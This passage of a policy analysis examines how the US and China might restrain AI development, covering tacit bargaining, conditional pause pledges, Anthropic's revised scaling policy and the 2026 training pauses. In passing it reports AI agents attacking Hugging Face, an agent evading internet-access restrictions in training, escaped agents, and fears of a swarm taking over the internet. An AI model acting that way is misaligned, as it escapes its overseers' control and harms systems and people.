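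In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) describes tacit bargaining, in which two sides reach an understanding although they cannot communicate fully, will not negotiate, or would not trust each other's promises. He tried out the idea with puzzles, one of which asked people where and when they would go to meet a stranger in New York if no place or time had been arranged. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

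People manage to coordinate without communicating when one choice is conspicuous and unique. When participants had to choose a meeting place on a map with one house and many crossroads, the 11 who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one. The obvious choice may suit one side better, but the other side often accepts it because it cannot propose an alternative.

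A complete ban is the easiest limit to recognise. The Isegoria blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* quotes Schelling's examples of gas, which armies did not use in the Second World War, and nuclear weapons, which they did not use in Korea. One gas shell would plainly have broken the ban on gas, but a rule allowing a little gas would have needed an agreement on how much and where.

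A limit on training compute is much less obvious. When Schelling asked 41 people to try to name the same sum of money, 38 chose a power of ten, but only 12 chose the same one, a million dollars. Governments have already picked different powers of ten for AI. President Biden's 2023 order required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, while the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵. Without talks, Washington might stop at the higher figure while Beijing expected it to stop at the lower one.

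Each side must also be able to tell whether the other is keeping to the limit, and to respond if it is not. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay he wrote in 1960, judged that the nuclear test moratorium met both conditions well enough. He admitted that without inspections nobody could rule out the most easily disguised tests. But each side would probably resume testing if the other did, and he thought the same expectation is what mainly enforces a signed agreement. He did not think the two sides had to trust each other, and he thought that pretending to do so could even stop them from seeing clearly what they had in common.

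Schelling wondered in print whether the nuclear test moratorium might last, but the Soviet Union ended it about a year later. He had also noticed that new technology can upset such an understanding. Between two conferences on a test ban, someone found a way to muffle underground explosions, which made a ban look harder to police. A method of training large models across many small sites would likewise make a limit look harder to police if it depended on watching large data centres.

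### Restraint that does not depend on the rival

A country practising tacit restraint holds back only while its rival does, whereas one practising parallel restraint would continue even if the rival stopped. The United States practised parallel restraint after 1991, when it kept its nuclear cuts although Russia had not completed its own. An outsider can hardly tell the two apart while both sides are holding back.

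*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel". Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, expects each government to reduce the risks of AI because its own security requires it. Talks would aim to make both countries' systems safer and to let each side know what the other does about safety. The Americans could explain how they test whether a model can design a new pathogen or evade its operators, and the Chinese could explain how they register and test models before release, a process that Sheehan says has not dramatically slowed innovation.

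Some safety methods also make a model more capable. Sheehan would share such a method even with an adversary if it made models 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. He does not expect officials to believe each other's promises. But he thinks that in a long technical conversation they can tell whether the other side has thought seriously about a danger, although this does not prove that it will act.

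Sheehan rules out bargaining, such as more Chinese safety work in return for more American chips. He argues that safety takes sustained effort and that a government that did it only as a concession would do it badly. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, go further, saying the talks should not even aim at shared norms. They want specialists to compare methods on a short list of technical problems, including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The agenda would exclude chip controls, Chinese access to American models and pressure on China to restrict its open models. They worry that Beijing would see such pressure as a hidden attempt to hold back its industry, especially since Washington encourages open models at home.

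MacCarthy and Schonander also have a practical reason for putting off negotiations over limits. At Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into trade and politics. Negotiating limits would invite more of this drift. MacCarthy and Schonander would consider red lines and restrictions on releases only after a long period of building confidence.

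Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, wants the talks to aim for agreements that would put "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". Only his approach aims directly at mutual restraint. But he too would keep chip controls out of the talks, and he also wants to tighten those controls, so it is unclear what China would gain by agreeing.

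Parallel restraint is easier to start, but it includes only limits that each government would accept even if the other did not. A government may accept a few weeks of testing before a release on those terms, but it probably would not give up a generation of models. In Roussel and colleagues' model, equal rivals need to fear a catastrophe much more to pause regardless of what the other does than to keep a joint pause.

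Sheehan's talks could still lead to more than parallel restraint if the two governments are in an assurance game and each wrongly believes the other is racing recklessly. The talks also require a willingness to share, which Trump did not show in September. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that China's official summary made the same point.

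Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement together before. He also said that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons, and that he had no assurance that Trump would keep to the statement, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

MacCarthy and Schonander treat the statement as parallel restraint. They argue that the two governments negotiated when and how to announce the policy, but neither made its own policy depend on the other's. The Pentagon had already adopted human control as policy in 2022, which supports this reading. The statement therefore required no change from the United States, and no public evidence shows that it changed Chinese practice. The visible change was in China's diplomacy. Beijing had recently declined to join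 a similar text in Seoul, and when a reporter reminded Sullivan of this, he left it to China to explain the difference.

A year later, neither government supported a broader commitment. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. The United States voted against and China abstained. According to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, the United States objected that the text ignored AI's potential benefits for such systems, and China's reasoning was similar.

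These votes are consistent with the 2024 statement, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution also covers the systems that detect an attack and advise leaders on how to respond. AI in those systems could cause a disaster even if a human formally remains in control, because a president might have only a few minutes to act on a false warning. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that many experts fear false or corrupted data could lead to a hasty launch.

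Other countries would have almost no way to detect a breach, and the first clear sign of one might come during a crisis. Governments keep nuclear command systems isolated and secret, so foreign observers cannot check what software does inside them or how much the people in charge rely on it.

### The 2026 understanding on military AI

The understanding that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting covers more than nuclear weapons, but its terms are less clear. Reuters quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without human involvement. The first version would require a person to take part when a drone picks a target, while the last might be satisfied if a general ordered the campaign.

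No Chinese text settles which version is right. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), based on the official news agency's account, reports Xi as saying that AI must always remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that at the same summit Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration that nuclear war must never be fought, so the leaders could put things in writing when they wanted to. Beijing may have found Bessent's version too broad, or the two presidents may have discussed the subject only briefly.

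There is no public sign yet that either country has changed its weapons or orders, though a few weeks is too short a time to expect it. Seven weeks before Bessent spoke, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd. The plan shows that the United States intends to rely more on these weapons, but it is not a breach, because such a command could keep people in charge of major decisions.

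Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and the two have yet to decide which operations count as major. Diplomats have struggled with such definitions for years. States at UN talks in 2025 still had not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI reports. After a strike, a rival would need the attacker's records to learn whether a person had weighed the decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation within seconds.

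Bessent said competition over AI would not affect the understanding, which makes it sound like parallel restraint. Such restraint may not survive a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so it can make decisions faster than its enemies. If leaving people out of decisions made one side much faster, commanders on the other would want to do the same. Liao argues that without defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations, and he wants governments to work out in advance how AI errors might start or widen a war.

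### Restraint by threat of sabotage

A government may also hold back because it expects its rival to attack if it does not. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI), argues that rivals would sabotage any state's bid to dominate the world through AI. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already roughly exists.

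A state that detected such a bid would start by spying on the project. It could then secretly interfere with the training run, attack the power supply or cooling, and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Since each side would expect this, neither would try to build a superintelligence that could overpower the other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make the sequence of responses clear in advance and to build large data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. The threat would deter attempts at dominance but not ordinary progress in AI.

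The main criticism is that nobody could tell when a rival had crossed the line. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a training run for a superintelligence may look much like one for the next commercial model. A state that waited for proof might act too late, and one that acted early might start a war over an ordinary commercial model.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer that AI projects are relatively easy to spy on and sabotage, and that governments could add transparency measures. The mildest responses would also do limited damage if mistaken. This reply is fair as long as security at AI companies is poor. But the companies need better security to stop thieves and hostile states from copying their models, and every improvement would make it harder for a rival to detect or disrupt a dangerous project.

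Attribution is also difficult. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. If escaped agents broke into a Chinese laboratory, Beijing could easily mistake the intrusion for American sabotage and retaliate. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September could reduce this danger if they ever use it.

### What a rival can see

Any unwritten limit on AI development depends on outsiders noticing when someone breaks it, and they cannot tell what a data centre's chips are doing by looking at the building. Spies may learn more, but a government may not want to accuse its rival in public because doing so would reveal what they found.

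A quiet period is also weak evidence of restraint. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Chinese laboratories have stopped large training runs, and then no major Chinese model appears for six months. If laboratories that are still racing go quiet for that long 40 per cent of the time, because a run fails or chips arrive late, Washington should raise its estimate only to

0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 38 per cent.

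In the worked example with a very damaging catastrophe, a country had to be 63 per cent confident that its rival was also pausing for pausing to be the better choice. Silence from the rival's laboratories would provide that confidence only if racing laboratories went quiet less than about 15 per cent of the time. These figures are invented, but outsiders would struggle to estimate the real rate because they know little about how often training runs fail.

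Even with perfect information, the two governments could disagree about what counts as a breach. A company might stop training larger models but keep improving an existing one, or let its current models design the next. Its government could sincerely consider that restraint while the rival considered it cheating. A written agreement would at least give them terms to refer to. Without one, the rival's main response is to resume its own work, so a misunderstanding could end the restraint on both sides.

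Talks also make it easier to combine limits that favour different sides. Schelling observed that a single narrow limit usually favours one side, while the biases in a larger package tend to cancel out. A freeze on compute would favour the United States, and a limit on open models would hurt China more than it would hurt the leading American companies. Both countries might accept the two limits together, but they would struggle to arrive at such a trade just by watching each other.

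Releases are much easier to observe than development. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found unknown weaknesses in software and that it would not release the model publicly. Anyone could check whether it did. Two months later it released Fable 5, a version with safeguards. Three days after that, the US government issued an export order, which was just as visible because Anthropic withdrew the model. If Chinese developers withheld models with similar hacking skills, Americans could see that too, and each side could respond if the other stopped withholding them.

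A developer can still use a withheld model to build the next one, and a rival may not see withholding it as restraint. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos so they could repair their own systems. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Beijing could reasonably conclude that the United States was keeping a dangerous tool for itself and its friends.

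## Pledges to pause if the rival does too

Rivals that monitor each other without communicating may disagree about what counts as a breach. Conditional pledges can settle this in writing without a treaty, because each side publishes its own promise and states what the other must do for it to take effect. Heads of AI companies have made several statements that resemble such pledges, but most omit the details needed to tell when the promise takes effect.

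### The terms of a conditional pledge

Suppose the United States promises that no American developer will start a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP once China imposes the same limit. This pledge depends on one other government, which must then make all its own companies comply. A company's pledge usually depends on several competitors, and each additional competitor makes it less likely to take effect. If each of five rivals independently had an 80 per cent chance of joining, the chance that all five would join would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

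The trigger can be an act, such as the Chinese limit, or a discovery. Under *Coordinated Pausing*, an older scheme for AI companies, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses some of its work, and its competitors pause related work when they hear of the result. They analyse the danger and take precautions before resuming. No developer has to volunteer to pause first, but one that expects to lose a lot from a pause has a reason to test less thoroughly.

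Both sides also need to know what will count as proof that the other has paused. Washington might accept a published Chinese law, or only inspectors' reports, or only its own intelligence. If the country making the promise is the sole judge of the evidence, it can avoid pausing by remaining unconvinced.

A pledge could expire on a fixed date, but then both sides will prepare to race once it ends. It could instead last until researchers meet a safety standard, but then the two sides must agree on who decides whether researchers have met it. The pledge also needs terms for withdrawal, usually a notice period, so that neither side can leave without warning.

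### Why nobody goes first

If each government promises to pause only after the other has paused, both keep their word if both pause or if neither does. Since both are racing when they make the promise, they can keep racing indefinitely without breaking it. In the worked example with a very damaging catastrophe, each country's payoff was −0.18 if both raced, and a country that paused alone got −0.60, so neither would want to pause first unless it was fairly sure the other would follow.

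Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would probably support a pause if every other company and country joined. With a condition that broad, any one company or country could keep the others racing by refusing to join. AI Impacts, a research group, asks why Hassabis, Altman, Musk and Amodei, who all warn of disaster, do not talk and agree to pause together. It considers the usual answer, that China would not join, too hasty, because nobody seems to have established that China's leader could not be persuaded by reason or incentives.

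The two governments could avoid waiting for each other by signing the same agreement, which would take effect for both on the same date, once both had signed. Signing first would not put a country at a disadvantage, because it could keep developing advanced AI until its rival signed too. American states have used this kind of condition in a compact on presidential elections, which takes effect only once states with a majority of the electoral votes have joined.

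Even in a prisoner's dilemma, such a rule would help two governments start a pause, because a common starting date means neither has to wait for the other. In the first row of the worked example, a joint pause was worth 0.50 to each side and a joint race 0.28, so both would gain by signing. But racing alone was worth 0.70, so each would also gain by breaking the pause once it began, and a common starting date does not prevent that.

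### An example with 30 days' notice

Two equally capable states, A and B, agree to the FLOP limit. It takes effect 30 days after the second state signs. Either state may leave with 30 days' notice, which ends the limit for both on the same day. If A signs on day 0 and B on day 50, the limit takes effect for both on day 80. Unless the agreement also requires them to stop any run still under way on day 80, both have a reason to rush large runs before then, as the nuclear powers rushed tests in 1958.

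Suppose a large run takes 90 days, and a state needs 10 days to get its chips and engineers ready for one. On day 200, B either gives notice or secretly starts a run.

| What B does on day 200 | A starts its run | B's model is ready | A's model is ready | B's head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives notice | Day 230 | Day 320 | Day 320 | None |
| Cheats; A finds out after 40 days and must give notice | Day 270 | Day 290 | Day 360 | 70 days |
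| Cheats; A finds out after 40 days and may restart at once | Day 250 | Day 290 | Day 340 | 50 days |
| Cheats; A finds out after 10 days and may restart at once | Day 220 | Day 290 | Day 310 | 20 days |

The notice period removes the advantage of leaving openly but does not prevent secret cheating. If A also had to give notice after discovering a breach by B, B would gain 20 extra days. A breach should therefore release the other side immediately, although a government that wanted to leave could then falsely claim one to avoid giving notice. A few days of inspection before the release took effect would make a false accusation harder, but would also give a real cheat those extra days.

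A head start of 50 days matters more when the rivals are close. A country seven months behind would still be behind after gaining 50 days, but if the two countries were level and about to automate their AI research, 50 days might decide the race.

### What the companies promised

In the best-known early promise, its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This differs from mutual restraint because only OpenAI would stop, and it would do so because the rival was close to succeeding, not because the rival had also held back. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether the rival was safety-conscious and how close it was, so outsiders would struggle to show that the promise applied.

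Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set levels of dangerous capability and the safety measures each required, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the measures were not ready, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. This original promise applied whether or not other developers took similar precautions, though the company kept the right to revise it.

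The company dropped this commitment in February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic explains that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this had not yet happened but considers it likely enough to prepare for. The new policy separates what Anthropic expects to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company will not promise to follow alone.

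Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also contains "competitor-contingent commitments", under which the company aims to meet the industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

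Anthropic has reason to hold back when it is well ahead, or when it trusts everyone else to hold back. Neither condition applies in a close race between companies that do not trust each other, which is where the temptation to cut corners is strongest in most models of such races. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what good safety work looks like, which makes it harder to be confident in a competitor. It would prefer outside bodies to judge every developer's case for safety.

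Holden Karnofsky pushed for the change inside Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic let people believe its commitments were firmer than that. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sees the change as abandoning many earlier commitments. Both accounts can be true, because Anthropic's rules allowed the revision, but a Chinese or American competitor would have been unwise to rely on a promise that Anthropic could rewrite when it became hard to keep.

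### The training pauses of 2026

The hacking incidents came to light five months after Anthropic removed the commitment, and Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training. OpenAI stopped for two weeks the reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

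OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asked a rival to pause too, and the Center for American Progress's account of the summer pauses mentions no Chinese developer that stopped in response. The two companies paused at about the same time, but each was responding to its own incident rather than to the other's pause.

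Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promised to extend its pause if a named competitor stopped too. Both instead called for coordination by others. Anthropic said the world would benefit if the industry adopted a lawful and verifiable way to pace development as soon as possible, and OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in favour of coordinating to slow future development as needed.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

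In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, took up the phrase that AI companies' employees had used in their open letter and set out a plan in three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives independent evaluators lasting access, much like that of its own employees, so they can check its training methods and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
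3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He now believes that researchers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities and used it well. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a devoted collective. He fears that a similar swarm could take over the internet within six to 12 months.

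Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Altman said he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too. Musk and Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Independent evaluators would supply some of the proof that a conditional pledge needs, but Altman's promise to admit them did not oblige OpenAI to slow down.

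In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls on legislators to go further by requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, setting speed limits that prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

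Amodei's usual answer to the waiting problem is for one company to go first and make the others look worse until they follow. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This probably works better between San Francisco firms than between American and Chinese ones. Qian reports that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries and struggle to attract researchers who are already in the United States, so they have less to lose when such a researcher prefers Anthropic.

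### Why Beijing would not see an offer of equality

In Amodei's second step, democracies would slow down by no more than the size of the American lead. He argues that if they slow down by more, Chinese projects that have not slowed down will overtake them. An advantage of this rule is that the United States could start following it today without trusting anyone.

The American lead may not provide enough time, however. Epoch AI puts it at seven months on average, and ChinaTalk would add about two more because American companies often use their best models internally for months before release. Seven to nine months is three to 17 months short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. In Gan's main example, a six-month lead lasts a year because the follower has less to copy once the leader halts. That would just reach the lower end of Amodei's range.

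*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks export controls and better protection against copying could widen the US lead over the next three to five years. If the dangerous swarm could arrive within a year, much of the extra time for caution would come too late.

The rule that a country may slow by no more than its lead creates a difficulty for Beijing. If China also adopts it, the United States would slow a little and China, being behind, would not slow at all. Both countries can therefore follow the rule without ever reaching mutual restraint.

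If China instead volunteers to slow down, the American lead grows. The United States may then slow down further or keep the larger lead, since nothing in the rule requires it to reciprocate. China therefore ends up second if it cooperates, and if it catches up, the United States stops slowing down. An offer of equality would let both countries reach the same limit and stop there. Amodei does not intend to make one, because he believes that a Chinese lead would put democracies in grave danger, and equality would make such a lead easier to achieve.

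Amodei sees room for narrower agreements. Kumari describes a ladder that starts with bans on certain dangerous uses, then moves to tests for acute risks, a global standards body, and finally limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Amodei considers a broad limit on AI progress much harder, because the incentive to break it could be enormous. He would accept an agreement only if both sides could verify it well, or if it covered so little that cheating would bring no decisive military advantage.

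The lead could also provoke China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to Beijing like "a closing window". He cites a 2025 report warning that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if they believed American companies were close to AGI. He also asks what counts as a lead, since one country may have the better model while the other has more factories using AI. A rule that depends on the lead must define it, because otherwise an American government could always find some measure on which it was not far enough ahead to slow down.

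The New Indian Express, in *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, likens the plan to Subversion, the outcome in Roussel and colleagues' model where the leader pauses and the laggard races. In that model, the further behind the laggard is, the more it must fear a catastrophe before it will pause. Restricting chips would widen the gap and make Chinese restraint harder to obtain, while showing Beijing good evidence of the danger would make it easier. According to the newspaper, Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

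### A catch-up period after a breakthrough

China Books Review's *Before parity* proposes a pledge that would apply equally to whichever country was ahead. It dates from the weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, when China apparently had no comparable model. When a new model passed a defined threshold well above the existing state of the art, its country would observe a "defensive catch-up period" so that others could repair their systems. Beijing would promise to do the same if a Chinese model ever overtook the American ones.

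In exchange for Chinese restraint, the United States would also immediately offer to have Anthropic's engineers use Mythos, up to a set limit, to look for weaknesses in the code of some important Chinese firms. Washington would restate its opposition to attacks on civilian infrastructure and promise not to carry out any itself. Closer cooperation would depend on measurable changes in China's behavior in cyberspace. The proposal treats more extensive controls as unrealistic until China has comparable capabilities.

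This addresses the waiting problem, because the country with the new model knows that it must act first. That country could also lose relatively little by holding back. Anthropic was already withholding Mythos, and China would benefit as others fixed programs that it also uses.

But the proposal does not specify how long the catch-up period would last or whether the leader must stop training, delay the model's release or merely refrain from using it in attacks. If training continues, the leader may have an even better model by the end of the period. Beijing would also have to trust American tests of a model it could not examine, at least until the two countries agreed on a common test.

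China's half of the bargain would require nothing of it until it took the lead, which might never happen. If it did, Beijing would have to keep an old promise just when it had the most to gain from breaking it. Any promise to hold back after winning, including an American one, has the same problem. An American catch-up period now would at least give Beijing an example to follow. It would also show the United States whether China was willing to restrain itself in cyberspace in return, which China could do without waiting for a breakthrough of its own.

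## Domestic and corporate obstacles to a credible promise

A leader who wants to keep a promise to pause may still fail, because other people at home can block it, evade it or abandon it later. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with a foreign government and with legislators, companies and voters at the same time. He used the term "win-set" for the range of agreements that would win enough support in a country. Two governments can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

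Suppose Washington and Beijing are negotiating over how much compute Chinese laboratories may have during a pause, as a share of the American total. Beijing needs at least 30 per cent, and the US president would accept 35. If the senators whose votes he needs will accept no more than 25, there is no deal, even though both leaders want one. If their limit is 32, he can cite that limit to refuse Beijing's request for 35. Because domestic opposition can help a leader bargain, a foreign government may suspect him of exaggerating it.

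A rival loses the protection of a government's promise whether the government breaks it for its own gain, which Putnam called voluntary defection, or cannot win domestic approval for it, which he called involuntary defection.

### The commitment problem

The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard account of the commitment problem in 1995. He asked why states fight when a bargain would spare both the damage of war. One of his answers is that a state that is growing stronger cannot make a binding promise not to use its strength later.

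In his model two states divide something valuable in every period. The rising state would win a war with probability *p*₁ now and *p*₂ from the next period on. It can offer its rival everything today, but both know that it will demand more tomorrow. As long as the rival could still expect some share later, it attacks now if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)².

Here δ is the weight a state gives to the next period relative to this one, and *c* is the rival's cost of war, measured in units of the prize's value for one period. If δ is 0.9, holding the whole prize forever is worth 10 units. If the rising state's chance of winning goes from 50 to 56 per cent, the rival attacks only if *c* is below 0.4. If the chance goes to 60 per cent instead, the rival attacks whenever *c* is below 4.

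Fearon's reasoning about war also applies to a pause. A country that will gain a small advantage later can compensate its rival now, but it may have nothing large enough to offer for a sudden jump in power, such as the one many people expect from automated AI research. The formula also treats each state as one person with constant aims, but in a democracy, someone other than the person who made the promise may break it.

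### Treaties and the next president

Two-thirds of the senators present must consent before the United States can ratify a treaty, so 34 of the 100 can block one. President Carter signed a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons in 1979, then asked the Senate to delay its vote after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The vote never took place, though both countries broadly kept to the limits for several years.

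A president can make an agreement without the Senate, but the next president can drop it just as easily. President Obama made the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran this way, and Trump left it in 2018 although international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again under Trump. Ratification only partly solves this problem. In 2002 President George W. Bush withdrew from a ratified treaty on missile defences without asking the Senate, after giving the six months' notice the treaty required.

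Congress would probably have to act, because a promise to China does not by itself stop an American company from training a model. Existing law is unlikely to let a president halt large training runs across the country, and companies would certainly challenge such an order in court.

The present leadership does not want that power. Formosa Deportiva's *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails* (2026), a reprinted CNBC story, quotes the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, as predicting that "we will lose the race to China" if Congress rushes to regulate AI. Bessent, who has ruled out a pause, was cautious for a different reason. According to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, he told the House Financial Services Committee that he feared the largest laboratories would shape the rules to keep out competitors.

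Because of these views, few agreements could win domestic approval in the United States while this administration lasts. But the 34 senators most likely to block an agreement with Beijing would probably come from the president's own party, and a president known for opposing limits could persuade some of them more easily than one who had always wanted limits.

### Investors, lenders and lobbyists

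The big American cloud companies plan to spend roughly $650 billion in one year, and they and their investors expect this to bring much higher earnings. The Center for American Progress thinks Chinese leaders worry less about their own laboratories than about an American one rushing out an uncontrollable model under pressure from competitors and investors.

How much a pause would hurt a company depends on who else pauses. If investors expect a hypothetical company to earn $20 billion this year, $40 billion next year, $80 billion in the third year and $160 billion every year after that, it is worth about $1,310 billion at a discount rate of 10 per cent. If all developers pause for a year, and the company's earnings stay at $20 billion for a second year before growth resumes, it is worth about $1,210 billion, or 8 per cent less. If it pauses alone, and from the second year on earns half of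 what it would under a joint pause, it is worth about $615 billion.

Shareholders might therefore accept a short joint pause. Lenders have less reason to be patient because their payments are due on fixed dates. The same company might have promised lenders $30 billion in the second year, expecting to earn $40 billion by then. After a joint pause, it would earn $20 billion and be $10 billion short. Developers that borrow to build will therefore find it harder to stop than those that pay from profits.

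A stock listing adds to the pressure on executives, who must tell investors about anything likely to reduce growth and often receive much of their pay in shares. American courts give directors wide discretion, so the law is less of an obstacle than people suppose. Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh the public interest against profit.

Companies can also try to stop limits from becoming law. In 2025 investors and technology executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political network called Leading the Future with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Lobbying has already affected policy towards China. The Center for American Progress writes that after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the administration reportedly considered acting against Chinese open models, but American technology companies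 objected and it took no action.

Industry pressure is mixed, since OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed their employees' open letter on pacing. But endorsing a limit that does not exist yet requires little of the companies, and their support will be tested when a particular bill would bind them.

### When slowing down together is illegal

A company can slow down alone without breaking competition law, but agreeing with its competitors to slow down together may violate the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Such an agreement could resemble a cartel, because every member would save money on chips while customers waited longer for better products.

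Two older cases show the antitrust risk. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the largest American car makers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled. In another case, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, holding that Congress had already chosen competition and that a professional body could not decide it was too dangerous.

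A court might treat a cap on training runs more leniently than a ban on bidding, especially if outside experts set the cap for safety reasons and it left prices alone. But the companies would not know how a court would rule until someone sued, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. Informal encouragement from the White House would not protect the companies, but a law ordering them to slow down would, because each would be obeying the government and would not need an agreement with its rivals.

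Congress has also permitted some cooperation between competitors. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can approve voluntary agreements that serve national defence, and companies that follow them gain a defence against antitrust suits. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. House proposals in September 2026 included a waiver that would let AI companies cooperate on safety and security, according to Formosa Deportiva.

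### What the White House Accord binds anyone to do

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, the six were the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and Brockman, who signed for OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

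Each company undertook to do four things:

- It will monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and use, including whether they hack other systems.
- An internal team will check that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check it too.
- An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure that someone fixes the problems.

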